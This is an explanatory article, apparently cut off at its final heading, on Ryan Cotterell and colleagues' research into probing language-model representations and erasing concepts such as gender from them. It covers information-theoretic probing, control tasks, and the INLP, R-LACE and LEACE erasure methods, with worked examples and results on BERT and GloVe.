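# Ryan Cotterell's work on probing and erasing concepts in language models

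## Who Ryan Cotterell is, and what probing and erasure are

Ryan Cotterell is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich who works on natural language processing. Some of his research is about the vectors of numbers that a language model computes as it processes a text. Probing means trying to find out what information about the text those vectors hold. Concept erasure means trying to remove a chosen piece of that information. Cotterell has co-written several papers on these subjects, including a 2020 paper that defined probing as measuring information and two papers that introduced the erasure methods R-LACE (2022) and LEACE (2023).

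In *Ryan Cotterell*, the biography he wrote for his lab's website, Cotterell says he took his first degree in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, his home city, and that Jason Eisner then recruited him for a PhD in computer science there. He lectured at Cambridge while still a doctoral student, according to the ETH Board's *26 new professors appointed at the two Federal Institutes of Technology* (2019), which also reports his appointment as tenure-track assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zurich. His biography gives the same rank, and his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Ryan Cotterell*, lists papers from 2025 under an ETH affiliation.

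Probing and erasure are a small part of his work. He has also published on computational morphology (how software can analyse and produce word forms), tokenisation (how to cut text into the units a model reads) and psycholinguistics, including models of how a reader's eyes move across a page. Rycolab, his group at ETH, also teaches formal language theory (the mathematics of which sets of strings a given kind of machine can recognise) and decoding (how to choose words from a model's probabilities).

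Tiago Pimentel is the first author of the 2020 paper, Shauli Ravfogel of the R-LACE paper and Nora Belrose of the LEACE paper. Cotterell is a co-author of all three, so the positions on probing and erasure in them are shared, not his alone.

### Representations, concepts and probes

The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love cheese". Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to show why tagging parts of speech can require the whole sentence.

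A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called the word's representation, and recomputes that list at each layer using information from the other words in the sentence. In the smaller standard version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that much of this research uses, the list has 768 numbers, so one can think of it as a point in a space with 768 axes. "Love" has a different point in each of the two sentences because BERT computes the point from the whole sentence. Older methods such as GloVe assign one fixed vector to each word in the vocabulary, so the noun and the verb share a point and can't be told apart by it.

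In this literature, a concept is a labelled property of the input, such as part of speech, grammatical number, or the gender of the person a text describes. The term is narrower here than in everyday use, because in probing a concept is just its set of labels. Someone has to supply those labels, usually by tagging each occurrence in a collection of texts by hand.

To build a probe for the noun–verb distinction, a researcher runs the tagged sentences through BERT, saves the vector for each "love", and trains a second model to predict the tag from the vector alone. BERT does not change during this training. The researcher then tests the probe on occurrences that were not in its training data. If it predicts their tags well, the vectors must contain information that correlates with whether the word is a noun or a verb.

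A probe's accuracy can be misleading. If "love" is a noun in nine out of ten occurrences, a probe that ignores the vector and always answers "noun" is right 90% of the time. Accuracy is also the same whether a probe is nearly certain of the right answer or barely leans towards it. Pimentel and colleagues instead use a measure from information theory.

### Counting in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a label before seeing anything else. If $p(t)$ is the share of occurrences with tag $t$, the entropy of the tag $T$ is

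$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t).$$

The entropy is 1 bit when noun and verb are equally likely, as for a fair coin, and about 0.47 bits when "love" is a noun nine times out of ten. There is less left to find out in the second case, which the measure takes into account and accuracy does not.

Cross-entropy scores the probe. For each test occurrence the probe gives a probability to each tag, and its cost is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit. A probability of 0.01, which is to say a confident mistake, costs 6.6 bits. Take four test occurrences on which the probe gives the correct tag 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.75. The costs are about 0.07, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.42 bits, and their average, the cross-entropy, is 0.2 bits. (Four occurrences are of course far too few in practice. The average over a test set is only an estimate, and it approaches the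 true value as the set grows.)

Mutual information is the quantity the researcher is actually after. It is the number of bits of uncertainty about the tag that disappear once one knows the representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty that would remain for a reader who knew exactly how likely each tag is given each vector. Nobody knows those probabilities, so nobody can compute the term directly. But a probe's cross-entropy, averaged over all the data, can never fall below it. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the cross-entropy equals the conditional entropy plus an error term, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative.

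A probe therefore gives a lower bound on how much information the vector holds about the label. If the two tags are equally likely, the label carries 1 bit, and a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits shows that the vector holds at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about it. The true figure might be 0.95 bits, in which case 0.15 of the 0.2 bits are due to the probe's imperfect predictions. A worse probe, with a cross-entropy of 0.7 bits on the same vectors, would show only that they hold at least 0.3 bits. A probe with a cross-entropy of 1.3 bits gives a lower bound of −0.3 bits, which tells us nothing because mutual information cannot be negative.

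This makes the evidence lopsided. A successful probe shows that information is present, but a failed one may mean either that the information is absent or only that this probe could not extract it. Anyone who claims that a concept is gone from a representation has to address the second possibility.

### Linear classifiers, projections and erasure

The work on R-LACE and LEACE deals with it by limiting the claim to a simple family of predictors, linear ones. Two dimensions are enough to see how they work.

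Suppose the representation of "love" had only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. A linear classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. With weights 0.6 and 0.8, the score is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, and the classifier might answer "verb" if the score is positive and "noun" if it is negative. If one verb occurrence is at (5, 0) and one noun occurrence is at (1.4, −4.8), their scores are 3 and −3, so the classifier gets both right. The points where the score is zero form a straight line, and the classifier only checks which side of it a point is on. (Usually the sum also includes a constant, so the line need not pass through the origin.) Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, converts the score into a probability. A score of 3 becomes a probability of 0.95 for "verb", and the probe's cross-entropy is computed from these probabilities.

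A projection can remove what this classifier relies on. The weights form an arrow, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The projection multiplies this arrow by each point's score and subtracts the result from the point. The verb, whose score is 3, moves from (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4). The noun, whose score is −3, moves from (1.4, −4.8) to the same place. Every other point in the plane also lands on the line where the score is zero, so applying the projection again changes nothing. In matrix form, with the arrow written as a column $w$, the projection is $P = I - ww^\top$, and $P^2 = P$ because repeating it has no effect.

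This kind of projection is orthogonal, which means that each point moves to the nearest point on the line. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, value that property because it keeps the change to the vectors small. They define concept erasure as finding a function that changes each vector so that the labels can no longer be predicted from it, while preserving as much as possible of whatever else the vector contained. Without the second requirement the problem would be trivial, since one could replace every vector with zeros. They work on vectors from a finished model, whereas earlier adversarial methods changed the model during its training.

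With real data, projecting out one direction rarely erases the distinction between nouns and verbs. The noun and verb points are spread across hundreds of dimensions, and after the first direction is removed, another classifier may still find a second one that separates them. R-LACE and LEACE address the problem of choosing these directions well.

A linear classifier may be unable to recover a concept even when the representation fully determines it. Suppose two nouns are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two verbs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the nouns from the verbs. The best a logistic regression can do is answer 0.5 every time, which gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so its lower bound on the mutual information is zero. Yet the product of the two coordinates is positive for nouns and negative for verbs, so the mutual information is actually the full 1 bit. A small neural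 network could easily learn this rule. A claim of erasure therefore needs to specify a class of predictors, because "no linear classifier can recover the concept" is a much weaker statement than "the information is gone".

### Containing a concept and using it

Someone outside a network may be able to read a concept off its representations even if the network doesn't use that concept.

The two-dimensional example shows how a representation can contain a concept that the network doesn't use. Suppose that the next step in the network computes only $0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$ from the vector. The result is 4 for both the verb at (5, 0) and the noun at (1.4, −4.8). A probe can tell the two occurrences apart without error, so the representation contains the concept. Projecting both points to (3.2, −2.4) erases the concept, but the result is still 4, so the network's behaviour doesn't change.

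A trained network can encode a property that its task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models whose task required a grammatical property, such as tense or the number of the subject, with models whose task did not. Because ready-made word vectors might already carry the property, the comparison includes models that learned their word vectors from scratch. Probes did about equally well whether or not the task required the property, so a high probe score is poor evidence that a model needs the property for its task. The paper also lists several ways in which a property and a task can be related: the property may be irrelevant to the right answer but correlate with another feature of the data, it may partly explain the answer, or it may provide a complete alternative way to reach it.

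Erasure can test whether a model relies on an encoding, which a probe's score alone cannot establish. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel, Cotterell and colleagues (2022) reason that if a model relies on an encoding, removing it should make the model worse at a task that depends on it. They tested this on BERT with number agreement, the choice between "is" and "are" to match a singular or plural subject. They found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of grammatical number to get the verb right, and that it has separate encodings for nouns and verbs. They also identified the layers in which information about number passes from the noun to its verb.

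The test is reliable only if the erasure removes all of the concept and nothing else. If the operation also damages other information in the vector, the model may do worse for reasons unrelated to grammatical number. If it removes only what linear classifiers can find, the model may still use a nonlinear copy, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it never used the concept.

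## Probing as measuring information

Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an accurate probe has two possible explanations. The representation may encode the property, or the probe may have learned the task from its training labels. A large enough network with enough labelled examples can learn any task from vectors that preserve all the input, so high accuracy does not show which explanation is right.

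Their remedy is a control task. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it wherever the word occurs, so every "love" might be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with English part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising, so its tiny advantage may have nothing to do with the representation. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by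 a tenth of a point.

The choice of measure can also reverse a finding about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which would help a probe on both tasks.

### The case for the best probe

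Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between the two explanations a false dichotomy. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information $I(T;R)$. The lower bound introduced earlier, $H(T)$ minus the probe's cross-entropy, holds for a probe of any size. If the vectors had no relation to the tags, even a huge network could not get its cross-entropy on the full distribution below $H(T)$. Since the bound never exceeds the true value, the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest estimate, and researchers should use it however complex it is. This went against the usual advice at the time, which was to keep probes simple.

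Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. Giving each word a single random tag removes the ambiguity of words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution is then a lookup table that returns the tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, because memorising words is part of knowing a language.

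### If every sentence has its own vectors

The same paper contains a theorem that undercuts this advice. It relies on the data-processing inequality, which states that applying a function to a variable can never increase the variable's information about something else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$, so the vectors cannot hold more information about the tags than $S$ does. Now assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. Then some function, $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$, recovers the sentence from the vectors, and the inequality applies to that function too:

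$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all of its terms are equal. BERT's vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

The proof does not depend on what BERT learned. An untrained network with random weights would have the same mutual information with the tags, provided it also gave different sentences different vectors. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far sentences determine their tags, which is a fact about English. If two models get different results, the difference comes from the probes' errors, which a researcher following the advice is trying to eliminate. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and write that, under their definition, looking for syntax in such vectors is "nonsensical". They end by urging the field to study "ease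 of extraction", meaning how easily a probe can extract the information, but do not define it. They note that counting a probe's layers would not work, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is wide enough.

In 2020, the assumption that different sentences get different vectors rested on an informal argument. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences sharing a vector seems infinitely unlikely. This argument would be conclusive if the vectors were drawn at random, but several operations inside a network can map different inputs to the same output.

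Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version for GPT-type models, which read from left to right. ("Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.) They represent each text by the vector at its last position and treat the squared distance between the vectors of two different texts as a function of the network's weights. Because the network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. They then show that gradient descent has probability zero of moving the random starting weights into the measure-zero set, so the result still holds after training. They also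 compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in real models and found no collision, meaning no two texts with the same vector.

The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. For a left-to-right model, the 2020 assumption is false as worded, because "love", as the first word, has the same vector in "love is blind" and "love conquers all". But the vectors of the whole sentence still identify it, which is all the theorem requires.

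Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing. This is right for properties that the text itself determines, but the model may not be able to use that information. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two vectors in their tests were 0.001 apart. Mutual information treats such vectors as fully distinct, whether or not any later layer could use the difference.

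### Control functions and eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and in place of control tasks they proposed control functions. A control function $\mathbf{c}$ leaves the tags alone and strips something from the representation. Theirs replace a word's BERT vector with a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

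$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R)).$$

The tag's entropy appears in both terms and cancels, so the gain equals the uncertainty about the tag given the fixed vectors minus the uncertainty given BERT's vectors. The gain cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality. With perfect probes, it would equal the information the sentence adds about the tag when the word is already known, which is again a fact about language.

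The experiment used multilingual BERT and hand-tagged texts in eleven languages. The fixed vectors came either from fastText, which learns one vector per word from a large body of text, or from "one-hot" encoding, which initially records only which word it is. For each estimate, the authors trained 50 neural-network probes with different settings, chose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on a test set.

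In English the part-of-speech tag has an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's vectors hold at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the tag. The best fastText probe left 0.39 bits, which gives at least 3.22 bits. The estimated gain is 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. Against one-hot vectors, which left 0.64 bits, it is 0.41 bits. Five of the languages show the range of results:

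| Language | Words in training data | Tag entropy (bits) | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

In part-of-speech tagging, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the entropy in each. The authors infer that the word alone nearly always determines its part of speech, which makes tagging a poor test of contextual vectors. They also tested dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. Context matters more for these labels, and BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, but the largest gain was 12%, in English.

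A negative gain is impossible in theory, so the Turkish and Tamil figures must come from the probes. Each cross-entropy is too high by that probe's own error, and the estimate is therefore

$$\text{estimated gain} = \text{true gain} + \text{fastText probe's error} - \text{BERT probe's error}.$$

In Turkish, the BERT probe's error must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. A BERT vector identifies its word in principle, but a probe has to learn to recover the word from it using a limited number of examples, whereas fastText gives a word the same vector every time. The amount of data is not the whole explanation, since Marathi had the fewest training words (2,997) and a positive gain. The English gain of 0.16 bits is also unreliable. Each cross-entropy gives a lower bound on information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound, so the true gain could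 be higher or lower.

### The dispute over controls

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy in the same information-theoretic terms. A probe's cross-entropy equals $H(T) - I(T;R)$ plus the probe's error, so it can be low for either of the reasons Hewitt and Liang named: the vectors are informative, or the probe fits the task well. The algebra is correct and does not contradict the lower bound. For a single representation, a better fit only brings the estimate closer to the true value. But the dichotomy matters when a researcher compares two representations, since one may score better just because its probe fitted better, as with the negative gains.

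Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that the two kinds of control are equivalent. If one measures selectivity in cross-entropy, its error has the same form as the gain's, apart from terms that do not depend on the probe. Their proof assumes that the controls are perfectly random, but fastText vectors are not. Their experimental evidence is also weaker than they suggest. Over more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was between 0.09 and 0.16. They call this high agreement because it matches the correlation between accuracy-based and entropy-based versions of a single criterion, but all of these correlations are low.

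Another doubt is about the premise that only the probe can learn random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe scored 74% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that representations may hold information that helps predict the random tags too. A control tag depends only on the word, so any vector that identifies the word also determines the tag.

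Control tasks are still used, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that a probe cannot score well just by detecting the position.

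### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its success. In their setup, one person has the vectors and the tags, another has only the vectors, and the first must send the tags in as few bits as possible. A good probe compresses the tags, but the receiver needs the probe too, so the bits used to describe it count toward the total. In the online code, both people train the same probe on the tags sent so far and use it to encode the next batch. The message is shorter when the probe learns quickly from the representation.

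On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Message length also distinguishes a trained network from one with random weights, which mutual information cannot do if both networks give different sentences different representations. In one comparison of part-of-speech probes, trained ELMo had an accuracy of 97.8% and a message length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for a version with random upper layers.

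Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. Their V-information is relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach. In the earlier example where no straight line separates the nouns from the verbs, the V-information is zero for linear classifiers and 1 bit for small neural networks. If the family includes every function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Encryption is a good illustration, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses: decrypting a message adds no information in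 the ordinary sense, but it adds a great deal for a reader who cannot break the code. This removes the paradox of the 2020 theorem, because BERT can make syntax more usable than it was in the raw sentence. The result now depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, and the theory leaves that to the researcher. (With linear classifiers as the family, zero V-information corresponds to guardedness, the goal of the erasure methods.)

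Cotterell and his co-authors made three attempts of their own. The first, *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), trains many probes and plots their accuracy against their complexity, measured for instance by how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels. It keeps the probes that no other probe beats on both counts and summarises this frontier by the area under it. The paper argues that neither quantity is enough alone. Judging by accuracy alone leads back to the theorem, while a strong preference for simplicity makes one-hot vectors look better than BERT, because a word's identity is easiest to extract from them. A dictionary lookup already scored 86% on English part-of-speech tags, so the paper recommends harder tasks. On full dependency parsing, which means recovering the whole tree of grammatical relations in a sentence, BERT scored 0.57 in English and fastText 0.40,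 but in Marathi fastText was slightly ahead. The ranking can also change with the measure of complexity, and the paper treats the choice of measure as an open problem.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) considers the amount of data instead of the complexity of the probe. Its Bayesian mutual information is the number of bits by which the vectors improve predictions after the probe has seen $N$ labelled examples. This starts at zero and, with unlimited data, approaches the ordinary mutual information, or the V-information if the probe's family is too limited, whereas description length grows without limit as the dataset does. Between these extremes, Bayesian mutual information can be negative. With few English examples of dependency labels, probes on BERT's vectors overfitted and did worse than predictions from label frequencies alone, while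 fastText's vectors helped from early on. Pimentel and Cotterell also withdrew part of their argument for harder tasks, because even part-of-speech tagging is hard when examples are scarce.

The third attempt derives the family of probes from the network. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that would use the information. They built a probe like an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from several words, and trained it to predict syntax trees. They estimate that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's best layer and far less from an untrained network. This choice of $\mathcal{V}$ is the least arbitrary in the series, but it measures what an attention head could extract rather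 than what BERT's heads do extract. Pimentel and colleagues also tested BERT's own heads with their weights unchanged, and none produced attention patterns that closely resembled syntax trees. Perhaps BERT spreads the tree across several heads, or perhaps it does not use the trees.

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tested syntax probes on "Jabberwocky" sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. Probes trained on normal text did worse on these sentences, one by 15.4 points on average, so their scores on normal text partly reflected meaning rather than syntax.

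### The same problem in causal methods

Researchers can test what a network uses by intervening on it. One such method, causal abstraction, tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher chooses an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then swaps the part that represents one variable between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

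Sutter, Minder and colleagues, including Pimentel, prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption, shared with the 2020 theorem, is that the network represents different inputs differently. They also trained powerful maps on language models with random weights, for the task of working out which of two named people receives something. The swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time, although these models cannot do the task.

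The proof no longer works if only linear maps are allowed, but this restriction assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that some concepts are not encoded that way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, the same problem that Pareto probing raised for probes. They found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score.

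## R-LACE: erasing a concept through a contest between predictor and projection

The early methods of linear erasure removed either too little or too much.

### From one direction to dozens

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word vectors trained on Google News. Simple arithmetic on these vectors produced the analogy in the title. The researchers took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This direction accounted for most of the variation, and they treated it as the gender direction. They projected it out of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and adjusted the gendered pairs so that each neutral word was equally far from both members of a pair.

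However, the neutral words kept their old neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) pointed out in *Lipstick on a Pig* that "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias before treatment and had an algorithm sort the treated vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words.

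Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from labelled data instead of choosing word pairs. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Project out the direction of its weights, so that its score is zero for every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier beats guessing the most common label.

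On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds lowered a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. For BERT's vectors, they used 300 classifiers. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

That count may reflect how INLP works more than how gender is encoded. Each round removes the direction that was most useful to one classifier, but removing a different direction might hurt the next classifier more. Suppose there are two verbs at (2, 1) and (0, −1) and two nouns at (−2, −1) and (0, 1). The weights (1, −1) separate them perfectly, with a score of 1 for both verbs and −1 for both nouns. INLP removes this direction, which moves the verbs to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) and the nouns to (−1.5, −1.5) and (0.5, 0.5). A classifier can still get three of the four right by answering "verb" only for the point at (1.5, 1.5). A second round would move all four points to (0, 0).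 Deleting the first coordinate instead of running INLP leaves one verb and one noun at (0, 1), and one of each at (0, −1), so no classifier can beat chance even though the second coordinate remains.

### The game

In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues search for this better direction by setting up a game. One player is a linear predictor with weights $\theta$, which minimises its loss on the concept's labels. The other is an orthogonal projection $P$, which may delete only $k$ directions and maximises the same loss:

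$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\right).$$

Here $x_n$ is a vector, $y_n$ its label, $\ell$ the loss and $\mathcal{P}_k$ the set of allowed projections. The paper writes the maximum and minimum in the opposite order. The order here matches how people use erasure, because they fix the projection before others train predictors. INLP optimizes only the predictor, then removes the directions it uses.

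For linear regression, where the loss is the squared error, the game has an exact solution. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a column $y$, both shifted so that their averages are zero. The best projection is

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{v^\top v}, \qquad v = X^\top y.$$

Up to a constant, $v$ lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label. If verbs count as 1 and nouns as −1 in the example above, $v$ is (4, 0), so the formula deletes the first coordinate. To see why one direction is enough, expand the predictor's squared error:

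$$\lVert y - XP\theta \rVert^2 = \lVert y \rVert^2 - 2\,\theta^\top P X^\top y + \lVert XP\theta \rVert^2.$$

Only the middle term could bring the error below $\lVert y \rVert^2$, and it is zero because $PX^\top y = Pv = 0$. The predictor can therefore do no better than $\theta = 0$, which predicts the average label every time. No projection can push its lowest error above that, since a predictor can always ignore its input. INLP's first direction is instead $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, which is (1, −1) in the example. The extra factor accounts for correlations between the coordinates, which helps prediction but makes INLP delete the wrong direction.

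For a concept with two values, $v$ points from the average vector of one class to that of the other. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tested this direction on GloVe and found that one projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 projections. Adding random projections to that one reproduced INLP's overall effects on the vectors, so INLP's later rounds seem to have removed little that was specific to gender. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a concept is linearly erased if and only if the class averages are equal.

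### Classification and the Fantope

Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula for logistic regression, so they searched for the projection numerically. This is hard because gradient methods move in small steps, and a small step away from a projection usually gives a matrix that is not a projection. For instance, one projection in the plane deletes the first coordinate and another deletes the second. The matrix halfway between them halves both coordinates and deletes neither.

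R-LACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, enlarges the set to its convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the allowed projections. This larger set is the Fantope. Its members are symmetric matrices that multiply each of a set of perpendicular directions by a factor between 0 and 1 (an eigenvalue), with a fixed total. A true projection has only factors of 0, for the directions it deletes, and 1, for those it keeps. The algorithm alternates between the players:

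1. Hold $P$ fixed and take a gradient step on $\theta$ that lowers the loss.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and take a gradient step on $P$ that raises the loss.
3. Move $P$ to the nearest matrix in the Fantope, by shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and cutting them off at 0 and 1.

At the end, the algorithm turns $P$ into a true projection by deleting the $k$ directions with the smallest eigenvalues. In a test with $k = 6$, the eigenvalues were already close to 0 or 1, so this rounding changed little.

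With logistic regression, the loss in the relaxed game is convex in both $\theta$ and $P$, because the score is linear in each. The paper is therefore not quite right to describe the game as convex for the predictor and concave for the projection, a combination that would make it well behaved. Gradient ascent on a convex function can stop at a projection that is not the best one, so the case for R-LACE on classification rests on experiments rather than a proof. The paper reports that the objective did not converge smoothly. As a safeguard, the researchers froze $P$ at intervals, trained a new predictor to convergence, and kept the $P$ that gave the highest loss.

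### Word vectors and biographies

The GloVe experiment used the 7,500 most male-associated and 7,500 most female-associated words. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. Its accuracy fell to about 50% after R-LACE deleted a single direction, but was still above chance after INLP deleted 20. Removing up to ten of Bolukbasi and colleagues' directions made no significant difference. R-LACE also did little damage to the vectors. The correlation between their similarities and human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.399 to 0.392.

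This contradicts the earlier conclusion that gender needs dozens of directions. But the labels in this experiment came from the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", which is itself a single direction in the same space. The second experiment, on biographies, does not have this problem.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, had collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, by searching for lines in which a name is followed by "is a" and a job title. A classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest of the text. Its true positive rate for women in an occupation is the share of those women whom it assigns to the right occupation. The true-positive-rate gap is the difference between the sexes:

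$$\mathrm{GAP}_{y} = p(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{woman},\, Y = y) - p(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{man},\, Y = y),$$

where $Y$ is the true occupation and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one. If a classifier recognises 60% of female surgeons and 75% of male ones, the gap is −0.15. And if women are 20% of surgeons, they will be only 17% of those it correctly identifies, so a recruiter who relied on it would see an existing imbalance grow. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gaps followed the share of women in each occupation, and that this pattern remained after they deleted first names and pronouns.

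Ravfogel and colleagues encoded the biographies with BERT, erased gender from the vectors and trained a logistic regression to predict the profession. The last column averages the gaps over all professions, as a root mean square:

| Treatment of BERT's vectors | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32 | 79.14 | 0.145 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.48 | 78.86 | 0.109 |
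| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.77 | 77.28 | 0.102 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98 | 79.09 | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21 | 71.94 | 0.099 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.52% of the time, so removing one well-chosen direction was enough to defeat the linear gender classifier. Removing INLP's first direction had almost no effect on the classifier. After 100 directions, INLP had lowered profession accuracy by 7 points and R-LACE by less than 2, so INLP's loss was partly due to which directions it chose.

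The true-positive-rate gap between women and men fell by only a quarter, although linear predictors could no longer predict gender at all. For a BERT model fine-tuned on the profession task, it fell only from 0.123 to 0.117. The authors caution that the link between predicting gender from a representation and this kind of bias is not clear-cut. *Null It Out* gives one possible reason. Erasure applies to the dataset as a whole, so gender may still be predictable within a single occupation, such as nursing, and the gap is measured within each occupation.

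### Nonlinear predictors

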